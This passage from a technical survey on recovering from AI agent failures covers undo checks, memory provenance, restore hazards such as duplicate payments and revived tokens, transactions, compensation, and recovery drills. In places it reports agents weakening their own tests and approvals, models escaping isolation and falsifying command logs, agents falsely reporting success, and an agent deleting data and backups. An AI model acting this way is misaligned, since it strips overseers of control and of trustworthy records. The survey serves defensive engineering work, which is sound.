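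The undo must work in all ten states that the model can learn from while making repairs, then in at least 19 of 20 hidden states similar to those and at least 19 of 20 with a different structure. EvoUndo also independently determines what each change affected, so a model can't pass by leaving an effect off its list. In a separate test, this check caught all 300 deliberate omissions.

The researchers gave a model 600 tasks that required it to modify a harness, with one attempt at each.

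| What the model changed | Worked and reversible | Worked but not reversible | Did not work well enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Middleware | 1 | 75 | 24 |
| Event listeners | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Several of these | 29 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 281 | 197 | 122 |

Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) failed the reversal check. A test of performance alone would have accepted all 197. Middleware, a series of steps that each request passes through, was the hardest to reverse because undoing a change to it means restoring both the steps and their order.

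The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then had up to four attempts to repair each undo without altering the change. With the original set of undo operations and general feedback, it repaired none of the 197. When the feedback also gave the exact location of each error, it repaired 38. When the researchers instead added operations for restoring middleware, listeners, files and connections, it repaired 180. The original set had no operation for restoring the order of middleware, so better feedback could not have helped with that. An operator should therefore provide a way to undo each type of change before letting an agent make it.

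The method did worse on 300 new tasks. Testing each undo in 20 visible states instead of two cut the observed rate of wrongly accepted undos from 16.8% to zero, but also cut successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A simpler method did better still. The researchers made one change, then a second legitimate one, and tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Second change elsewhere in the harness | Second change in the same part |
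|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo never succeeded where the second method failed. For ordinary settings and files, saving the old values is simpler and more reliable. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for state that a harness can't simply copy back, but they haven't shown that it works better there. EvoUndo also doesn't cover outside services, where effects such as a sent payment still need a compensating action.

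A reversible change isn't necessarily safe either. Switching off an approval requirement usually means changing one setting, which is the easiest kind of change to reverse in these tests. But the agent could do a great deal of damage before anyone switched the requirement back on.

### Fixed and writable parts

One remedy is to decide in advance which parts of the harness the agent may change. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* calls these the declared changeable parts. Each harness would come with a list of what may and may not change, who can authorise a change, and what enforces the limit. In the paper's example, based on Claude Code, project instructions, tool settings and even permission rules may change if the user or the organisation's policy allows it. A part counts as fixed only if an enforced policy or file control protects it.

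Shah and Kathrotia are stricter. They argue that a harness that can change must never control its own permissions, the tests used to grade it or its audit logs, and that a modified harness must never have more access than the version it replaces. For the same reason, the harness should not control the mediator's policy.

Their experiment suggests that fixed checks needn't prevent improvement. A separate model proposed changes to a small coding harness, one part at a time, and checks outside the harness accepted or rejected each change. The final harness solved 16 of 40 new tasks, compared with 2 for the original and 17 for a version rewritten without those checks. It also processed about a tenth as much text per task as the unrestricted version. Nobody attacked the harness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the checks would stop a hijacked agent.

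The split protects rules and tests much better than it protects memory, which has to stay writable. A false note such as "the user has approved all payments to this supplier" can do as much harm as a changed instruction.

### Recording where a memory came from

Versioning with provenance keeps the earlier versions of each entry and records where each came from. In terms of the overlap condition, provenance gives the defence more to observe, so it can distinguish a note that came from the user from one that came from a web page.

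A record of where a memory entry came from has to survive when the agent rewrites the entry. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent summarises a hostile page, the summary may no longer contain the phrases a filter would recognise. *MemLineage* (2026) therefore gives each entry a signed record of its writer, its source and the entries it derives from. An agent may still use an entry derived from outside material, but the system refuses sensitive actions that depend too strongly on one. The agent could then use a fact from a web page in a report, but not to justify a payment. The system doesn't have to decide whether an entry is harmful when the agent writes it.

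*Clawed and Dangerous* proposes a fuller record that links each entry to the user's request, the tool call that produced it and the capability that allowed the write. If an operator later finds that a session was compromised, they can quarantine everything written during that session.

Provenance shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that penalising untrusted sources more heavily can improve accuracy but can exclude legitimate evidence. For example, an agent that researches suppliers online needs information from websites its owner doesn't control.

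### Approval from outside the agent

A person or a separate program can approve changes that the agent shouldn't make alone. In *PerMIT* (2026), when someone confirms an untrusted memory entry, the system writes a new, trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. The self-state study suggests having a trusted program handle all updates, or allowing updates during a separate phase, but its researchers did not build or test either.

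Requiring approval for every memory write would soon cause approval fatigue. At 2.09 changed items per session, 100 operations sessions a day would produce about 209 requests. Changes to permissions, tests and approval rules should be much rarer and can do more harm, so they are a better use of a reviewer's attention.

A reviewer also needs to see how changes add up, because each one might look reasonable alone. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval that governed the tool. The paper calls this pattern progressive envelope degradation and proposes recording the configuration at release and at the start and end of each run, along with every important change in between. A reviewer could then compare the current harness with the released one instead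 of judging only the latest edit.

Those records must be out of the agent's reach, but protected storage can't guarantee that they are complete or accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The paper cites an independent investigation that found the agents had shared ways to make a recorded command differ from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. The paper therefore recommends recording each change at the point where it takes effect and regularly comparing the log with the configuration in force.

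## When does a restore leave the system unsafe or wrong?

A successful restore from an intact restore point can still leave the system in a bad state. An agent's work is spread over several places, and a restore usually reverts only some of them.

### Parts that come from different times

| Where state lives | Examples | What a restore does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Project files | Coding agents such as Cline can restore it without the task history |
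| Agent memory | Conversation, progress through the task | LangGraph, a framework for building agents, restores this but not the files |
| Permissions | Approvals, single-use tokens, revocations | Depends on where each one is stored |
| Outside services | Bank records, mailboxes, remote databases | Nothing |

Some products save more. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud machines, can save a machine's files together with its running programs, but a bank's records still stay as they are. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe what a restore produces as a combination:

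restored system = (saved parts at t₀, other internal parts as the restore leaves them, outside world at t₁)

Here t₀ is the time of the checkpoint and t₁ is the time of the restore. Each part may be genuine even though the parts never existed together.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Someone then restores the files from before the cleanup but keeps the task history. The agent may then release the infected files, because its records still show that the scan passed. If the record had included a checksum of the scanned files, the agent's harness could have detected that the restored files were different. Wu and colleagues identify five general ways in which a rollback can go wrong like this, and report that such failures recur across the five frameworks they tested.

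Even a restore limited to the workspace can be incomplete. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials in which a scripted agent made a bad change, undid it and tried to continue. After Git restored the files it was tracking, a median of 73 differences remained, and the task could not continue correctly in any trial. Deleting the untracked files as well allowed the task to continue correctly in 12 trials, but the other three failed because Git had not restored the files' access permissions. Cordon, the researchers' own system, succeeded in all 15 because it had kept the changes in a separate copy and only had to discard that copy.

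A restore may also bring back the mistake that caused the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to diagnose 95 failed runs, and concluded that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, so in a run of 100 steps, a checkpoint from step 50 would usually contain the error. The researchers did not measure how often people would agree with the model's diagnoses. The runs also contained almost no changes to outside services, where a restore can do the most harm.

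### A payment made just before a crash

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference, A, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then asks a service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference, B. The bank has never seen B, so it makes a second transfer.

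| | Before the payment | After the payment | After the restore | After the retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory | Transfer to do | Transfer done | Transfer to do | Transfer done |
| Reference the agent holds | None | A | None | B |
| Money Bob has received | $0 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

In the third column, the money is gone but the transfer is still on the agent's list, a combination that never existed before. In the example, Bob runs the confirmation service and causes the crash on purpose, but an accidental crash would have the same result. The bank's records look normal because they show two transfers with two different references.

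An idempotency key is meant to prevent this by letting a service recognise a repeated request and return the first result without acting again. Reference A would have worked as a key if the agent had sent it twice. But the agent created A after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it.

An ordinary program can often avoid the problem by sending exactly the same request again, but a language model writes the request afresh. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output even with deliberate randomness switched off. Computing the key from the text of the request doesn't reliably help because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the new request may differ from the old one, which would give it a different key.

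The harness should therefore supply the key, and the key has to survive the restore. If the harness saves the key in a checkpoint, the key survives a restore to that checkpoint but not to an earlier one. A key derived from an invoice number survives any restore because the harness can compute it again, but the harness then needs something extra to distinguish two genuine instalments on the same invoice. The bank must also store the key. If it deletes keys after a day, a restore two days later can still cause a second payment.

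Zheng and colleagues tested the failure on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. This proof of concept shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice, because the researchers placed every checkpoint just before the payment. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. Google's documentation for its agent development kit warns that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it.

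### Replaying the old result or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence to address two failures: Action Replay, in which the agent makes a duplicate payment, and Authority Resurrection, in which the agent regains a permission it has already used up. A component between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call, including the tool's name, the arguments and the branch of work the call belongs to. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with this record, separating details that normally change, such as reference numbers, from those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

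If the agent asks again to send Bob $500, ACRFence returns the saved confirmation and sends nothing to the bank, so the agent can continue with correct information. If the agent asks to send the $500 to Carol instead, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier payment and requires it to start an explicit new branch. An operator can therefore still go back and try something different on purpose. The new branch prevents the agent from continuing as if Bob had never been paid, but it doesn't reverse the payment.

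If the model mistakes a genuine second payment for a repeat, Bob doesn't get his money, but the agent receives confirmation that he did. If it mistakes a repeat for a new payment, the agent may start a branch and pay twice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misclassify calls and that an attacker may try to fool it. They haven't built ACRFence, so its accuracy and speed are unknown. For payments, a fixed comparison of the invoice, amount and recipient would be easier to verify than a model's judgement, but someone would have to write one for each tool.

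The record must also be stored outside the state that the restore rolls back. The system must write an entry before it sends the request, as Zhang's runtime does, because otherwise a crash between the payment and the entry would leave the payment unrecorded.

### Permissions that must stay revoked

Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her data. An employee gives the job to an agent, a manager approves it with a single-use token, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then restores the agent to its state after the approval but before the deletion. Its memory contains the token again but no record of using it, so the employee can direct the agent to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues found that both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected the reuse.

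Two attempts are a very small sample, but the result follows from the design, because a signature proves that someone issued the token but not that it is still unused. Naming the customer in the token would also have prevented this misuse, provided the server checked the name. This is another reason for operators to limit who may carry out a restore.

A list of used tokens is no help if the restore returns the list to an earlier time as well. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of the database. The same can happen to any permission stored with the data. If a company withdraws a contractor's access on Tuesday and restores Monday's database on Wednesday, the contractor can get back in. The safe rule is

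valid grants after a restore = grants in the snapshot − grants revoked, expired or used up since

Restoring a snapshot can bring back permissions that were revoked after it was taken. Before reopening the system, the operator has to reapply those revocations from a record that the restore does not touch. Some grants issued after the snapshot will also be missing. Their holders will probably complain, but a permission that has wrongly come back may go unnoticed.

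Restoring the mediator's database requires the same care because it can revive revoked capabilities. Some mediators use a counter to detect outdated approvals. If the restore also sets that counter back, it may later reach the same number again and match an old approval.

### Checking a recovery plan before and during execution

Agents often recover from a failed tool by finding another way to do the task, without restoring anything. Ma and colleagues showed that agents may then skip a required backup or security scan. Permissions can also change before the agent acts, so their system, Argus, checks a recovery plan twice.

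The operator first specifies what each kind of effect requires. An upload, for example, needs a clean scan and an authorisation, both tied to the file's exact contents and its destination. When the agent proposes a new plan, Argus tests it step by step, using copies of the files for file operations and uploads. A plan fails if it changes a file before backing it up, even though a safe plan contains the same two steps. A plan that passes receives a single-use identifier tied to the state in which Argus tested it.

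When the agent submits the plan for execution, Argus rejects the plan if that state has changed and otherwise repeats the trial. It then checks the requirements again immediately before each real effect. If a requirement no longer holds, Argus stops the remaining steps and reports what the agent has already done.

Ma and colleagues tested this with 448 scripted cases covering files, uploads, databases and payments. Half the cases used a version of Argus that relied on permissions from the start of the session, and the other half used a version that looked up current permissions before every effect. In 112 cases for each version, the permission changed after planning, for example because someone revoked it or it expired. The version with the old permissions rejected none of these operations, and the version with live checks rejected all of them. Recovery still succeeded in all 16 cases where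 the permission remained valid. In one payment case, raising a fee from 20 to 21 required a new approval, although the higher fee was within the permitted limit.

No model chose the steps in these cases, and the payments went to a local ledger. The cases confirm that the live check works as designed, but they don't show how quickly a revocation would reach services spread over many machines. The trial run also deserves less credit than the checks during execution. In 864 runs with real models, only 23 plans passed the trial, and 21 of those ran.

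Telling the model about a problem is a poor substitute for these checks. In a separate experiment of 1,296 runs, agents received authentic evidence that a protection had failed, but in 68 runs they still planned the unprotected operation. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

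### Holding effects back until the task is ready

A recovery plan is simpler if fewer effects have already happened. Databases limit these effects with transactions, which make a group of changes permanent together or not at all. Atomix and Cordon apply transactions to an agent's tools.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether they can be reversed. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the car booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it closes the list of effects, waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still interfere, and sends the email.

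The waiting matters when several agents share a resource. In one test, some agents tried to cancel an order while others changed its delivery address. When each call was locked separately, an average of 4.9 conflicting changes went through per run. With Atomix, none went through in 100 runs.

Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing actions in an outbox, and records which earlier results each new result draws on. In an example from the Cordon paper, an agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarizes the failure, and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and a filter may miss the key if the summary has changed the key's form. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and block it before it leaves the outbox.

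The outbox also helps prevent the double payment. It stores each action's idempotency key and whether the action has gone out, and both survive a crash. If an action may already have reached the bank, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it leaves the case for someone to review, which may delay the payment but keeps the customer from paying twice.

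Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens to a message when its task fails, running 100 trials for each of five causes of failure.

| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method sent all 500 messages it should have sent. Two older techniques also sent no unwanted messages once the researchers adapted them to the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding the message, which is not unique to Atomix. The last row shows how much the result depends on the person who classifies each tool.

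Atomix has less of an advantage when the task contains nothing irreversible. On simulated shop tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, it finished 17 of 30 cleanly, while restoring a checkpoint and retrying finished 16. The other methods, including compensation, finished at most 7%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues report that Cordon stopped all 45 of their risky workflows before any harm became permanent, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. They built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules check for, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. When the test approved every held action, Cordon raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

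An action can be delayed only if the agent can continue without the real result. An agent that needs a payment's receipt number for its next step can't continue with just a message that the payment is queued. The operator then has to let the payment through first and treat the remaining steps as a separate transaction.

A system also can't make a group of outside effects all-or-nothing without the services' help. If Atomix releases two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent, and Atomix can only record and report the partial result. Both systems are research prototypes, and neither controls actions that bypass it to reach a service.

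### Offsetting effects that have already happened

Compensation lets effects happen immediately and offsets them if a later step fails. *SagaLLM* (2025) follows the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. Each operation is paired with another that offsets it, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. If the third operation in a task fails, the system runs the offsetting operation for the second, then the one for the first.

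Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find these partners and work out their inputs. A mistake could leave an effect in place or cancel the wrong thing. Their own system records every tool call and its result in a lasting log. When a call fails, the system retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and offsets each completed call. It passes the flight's confirmation number from the log to the cancellation tool, so the model doesn't have to remember it.

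RAC takes each compensating action from the tools' own descriptions or from the developer where possible, and asks a language model if neither supplies one, so it reduces the dependence on a model without removing it. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and in text processed than recovery planned by a language model. Those figures don't measure whether every compensation was right.

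RAC's most dangerous assumption is that a tool has no side effects if RAC finds no partner for it. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. A tool that sends email may have no partner because nothing can unsend an email. RAC would then skip the email and could report a complete rollback. Atomix is safer because it marks an effect that can't be undone as unresolved and reports it to the operator.

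Compensation can also fail in the same way as the original action. If the agent crashes just after issuing a refund and a restore erases the record, the agent may issue the refund again. Refunds therefore also need idempotency keys that survive a restore. Some compensations depend on another party. The bank may be unable to recover the second $500 if Bob has already withdrawn it.

### Effects that neither method can reverse

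Delay and compensation work best together. A harness can delay the effects that nothing can undo and let the agent carry out the ones it can cancel later.

| Effect | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| File changed in a separate copy | Discard the copy | Restore the old file |
| Hotel booking | Hold it, if the agent can work without the confirmation | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Payment | Do not send it | Ask for a refund |
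| Email | Do not send it | Send a correction, though people may already have acted on the email |
| Disclosed secret | Block the message | Replace the key or password, though readers keep what they have learned |
| Physical action, such as unlocking a door | Do not start it | Lock the door, though someone may have come in |

The best way to compensate for a disclosed secret depends on what the secret is. An operator can make a leaked access key useless by replacing it, but an attacker may already have used it to copy data. A customer's medical history can't be replaced, and no restore can make the recipients forget it. Deleting the message that disclosed it from the company's own records may only make it harder to find out who received it.

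An outbox can also be too late to prevent disclosure. If another company hosts the model, the harness sends that company the logs as soon as the agent reads them, before there is any message for the outbox to hold. To keep the access key from that company, the harness has to remove it from the logs before sending them to the model.

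## How has recovery performed in real use, and how should it be tested?

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from tests that designers ran on their own systems. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked instead for public reports of people using recovery mechanisms on real work. The survey covers 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses such as Gemini CLI and Aider, 12 runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research prototypes. It grades each on eight recovery mechanisms, under rules that Hapuarachchi froze before collecting any data.

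A mechanism counted as used in practice only if an identifiable person described using it in a real run. Of the 38 harnesses and runtimes, 36 had at least one such report. The 128 reports describe 19 full recoveries, 54 partial recoveries, 45 failures and 10 unclear outcomes.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 |
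| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback of the agent's own changes | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | – |

Resuming from a checkpoint failed outright in 13 of the 27 reports about it. Typically, users had to delete old lock files by hand before a session would resume, or the session resumed without its settings. Rollback sometimes destroyed good work along with the bad. An Aider user who undid a faulty edit also lost their own uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, another coding harness, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

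None of the 25 reports about logs describes an outright failure, but in 18 of them recovery was partial or its outcome unclear. Logs are judged by an easier standard, because a log only provides information, and a person does the repair. Where logs helped, a saved transcript or record of events let the operator work out what had happened and repair it. In the Kilo Code case, the revert command covered a fixed, incomplete set of edits. A log of every file each sub-agent had changed would have let the user find the remaining edits and undo them.

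### Why these are not failure rates

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from the operator is an issue on GitHub, where people report problems. The survey also records one outcome for each pairing of system and mechanism, so a million successful rollbacks in one product count as a single outcome, which may be recorded as a failure.

Rollback has done much better in some benchmarks. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a harness that sets up software environments and returns to an earlier checkpoint when an earlier step caused the failure. Across four benchmarks, 14 of the 20 runs that needed a rollback succeeded. Installing software has few effects outside the machine, which probably makes it one of the easier jobs to roll back.

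The survey's grades are also somewhat uncertain. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded all the systems separately and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. In 35 cases they agreed that somebody had used a mechanism but disagreed about how the run turned out, so the distinction between partial recovery and failure is unclear. Model-based agents also settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against the evidence, but no second person did so independently. Hapuarachchi also helped write RAC, one of the 12 prototypes, and discloses this.

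*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) avoids the bias towards complaints by inspecting the deployment files of 433 open-source systems built with LangGraph. Of the 265 systems that need to keep conversations, paused tasks or memories between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose them when the process restarts, and 110 (41.5%) would lose them when the platform replaces the container, as it does in an ordinary update.

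The researchers then caused such events on 12 of the systems. Fourteen of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred, and all seven guarantees they expected to hold did. Some failures come from incompatible defaults. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal, but Docker kills the process after 10. Developers' repairs fully restored the missing guarantee only about two-thirds of the time, so repairs need testing too. The sample consists of public repositories with at least ten stars, and it doesn't show how many of these systems serve customers.

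### Guarantees that have not reached products

The 12 research prototypes, which include Atomix and RAC, have a total of 56 stated recovery guarantees, 12 of which have a formal definition or proof. Hapuarachchi found no reports of any of these guarantees working in real use. Eleven of the prototypes had evidence only from benchmarks or demonstrations. The exception, AgentScope, is a general framework for building agents, and its evidence comes from its vendor.

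The gap is widest for compensation. Researchers have measured it in three prototypes, but none of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offers it for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two of the 38, Langflow and Letta, clean up their own internal writes when a later step fails. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, its user still has to arrange the refund.

Products rely on prevention instead, and 37 of the 38 provide both human approval and sandboxing. They also offer checkpoints and undo commands to repair damage that gets through. Their makers seldom publish measurements of how well these work, so an operator who wants to know has to test them.

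### Interrupting the agent at five points

Jarmak's monograph sets out such a test. It begins with a written claim that names the fault, the state or effect to protect, how the work should continue, and the measurements that will show whether it continued that way. For an agent that files support tickets, the claim might be that if its process dies while creating a ticket, a replacement finishes the job and exactly one ticket exists.

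The operator first runs the task without a fault, because otherwise they can't distinguish poor recovery from inability to do the task. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks, once normally and once with the reply lost after the service had acted. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time.

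The operator then stops the process abruptly at each of five points. The table applies to a harness that records each intended request before sending it.

| Where the process stops | Tickets at the service | Record that survives | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request goes out | None | Intention | Create the ticket |
| After the request goes out, before the service acts | None yet | Intention | Repeat the request only under the same idempotency key |
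| After the service acts, before its reply arrives | One | Intention | Find the ticket and carry on |
| After the reply arrives, before the harness saves it | One | Intention | Find the ticket and carry on |
| After the harness saves the result | One | Ticket created | Start the next step |

The surviving record is the same at the first four points, but the ticket exists at only two of them. The replacement therefore can't choose correctly from its own records and has to query the service.

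An agent that asks the service whether its first request went through can still get a misleading answer, because the request may arrive after the check. Li (2026) found in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that leading models told to act exactly once repeated a write in 0.5% of episodes when a check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. Offering an idempotency key on every write cut the overall rate of repeats from 28% to 4%.

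A key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it. In Sah and colleagues' tests, 45.4% of trials still produced duplicates when every write had a key, because only three of the 12 tasks used a service that checked keys. The operator should therefore test the five interruptions separately on every outside service the agent can change.

### Making sure the test itself works

Jarmak advises stopping the process at a named point in the code and confirming that it died there. If it didn't, the trial is invalid and doesn't count as a pass. A timer works poorly for this because the process may be doing something harmless when the timer fires. The test software must also not give the replacement information it wouldn't have in a real crash, such as the fact that the ticket already exists.

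Testing a deliberately bad recovery method helps catch such errors. This method restarts the task from the beginning without checking anything, so it should create a second ticket whenever the first already exists. If it passes, the test is probably leaking information or triggering the failure at the wrong moment.

Faults can occur without a crash. A worker may lose its right to a task but keep working after a replacement takes over, or a slow reply may arrive after a retry begins. In the first case, the service or mediator should reject the old worker's changes. Jarmak also recommends testing the recovery code itself for faults, since a cleanup routine that deletes apparent duplicates can delete the only good copy.

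### Checking what happened outside the agent

The result has to come from the ticket service because the agent's report is unreliable. In Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. The operator can count tickets with a separate program that reads the service directly.

Preventing repeated actions isn't always enough for recovery. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model outputs against a simulated service and injected ten kinds of fault. A full set of safeguards produced no repeated effects in 200 trials, compared with 117 in each of three simpler set-ups. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that checks the service after a crash, there were still no repeats. But in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the system couldn't tell whether the action had happened, so a user waiting for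 a refund would be stuck.

The full set of safeguards ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest set-up. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. An operator should decide before the test whether leaving actions unresolved is acceptable. It probably is for payments, but an agent that posts routine status messages could reasonably continue without saved evidence.

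Advising an agent how to recover can lower its success rate, so the advice should be tested like any other part of the recovery system. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such advice with a neutral reminder to take another turn, using agents that worked in a real installation of GitLab. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 65.7% with the reminder and 57.4% with the advice, while the results for two other models were inconclusive. In the 20 pairs of runs where only the advised agent failed, it had met a rate limit and made no further tool calls. The advice told the agent to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may explain why it gave up. In a later study, a revised version of the advice produced 161 correct results in 192 planned runs, against 142 for the neutral reminder.

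### Restoring without the agent's credentials

PocketOS's agent deleted the data and the backups with a working credential. Stopping a process only tests recovery from a crash, so a drill for the PocketOS case also has to check that the agent's credentials can't reach recovery material, as Jarmak's rule requires.

The operator builds a disposable copy of the system with its own snapshots, permissions and encryption key. A tester uses every credential the agent can reach, including keys left in files, to try to delete the snapshots, shorten their retention and schedule the key's deletion. The tester records any attempt that succeeds as a finding. The tester then destroys the copy's live data, revokes all of the agent's credentials and hands over to someone who may use only credentials the agent never held.

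Revoking the credentials during a drill can expose unnoticed dependencies. For instance, the restore script may read the database password from the harness's store, or the recovery account may use the same single sign-on system as the agent. In either case the restore stops, and the operator learns of the problem before a real outage.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example runs this drill. It takes snapshots on the hour, the tester destroys the data at 14:40, and the shop processes its next correct order at 16:10.

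| Measure | How to count it | Shop's result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | From the last correct operation before the damage to the first one after it | 90 minutes |
| Data lost | Records that existed before the damage and are missing afterwards | 40 minutes of orders, about 11 |
| Repeated effects | Outside effects beyond those the task required | 2 duplicate confirmation emails |
| Unresolved effects | Requests whose outcome nobody can establish | 0 |
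| Destructive permissions still reachable | Ways the agent can destroy data or restore points outside its grant, checked again after the restore | 1 revoked role, which the snapshot brought back |

The shop should set limits for the first two measures in advance, based on how much an outage or a lost order would cost. The last measure has to be zero, because a shop that restores its data in 90 minutes but also restores a role that can delete the snapshots could lose everything the next day.

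When the clock starts and stops can change the first result a great deal. If the shop had stopped the clock when the database restarted, it would have left out the time to check the data and reopen. The drill also leaves out the time to notice the damage, because everyone involved knows when it happened. The shop can measure that separately by having someone corrupt a few records in the copy without telling the people who monitor it.

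A few successful trials don't show that failures are rare. If an agent creates no duplicates when interrupted 20 times at the same point, the true duplication rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 clean trials to lower that limit to 1%. Both figures assume independent trials, and repeated runs of one task aren't independent. Xu's 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, for example, reuse 24 cases.

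Some tests should also interrupt the same run more than once. Jarmak cites Vogel and colleagues (2024), who tested data-processing software and found that the effect of a failure changed as more failures followed. Queues may grow and abandoned locks may pile up, so the third recovery can take much longer than the first, and an average recovery time would hide this difference.

Jarmak's demonstration passed all 13 of its checks, but it interrupted only one activity at one point, and Jarmak claims nothing beyond that configuration. Any later change to the model, permissions, retry rules or backup settings can invalidate a pass, so the operator should record the configuration with each result and repeat the drill when it changes.
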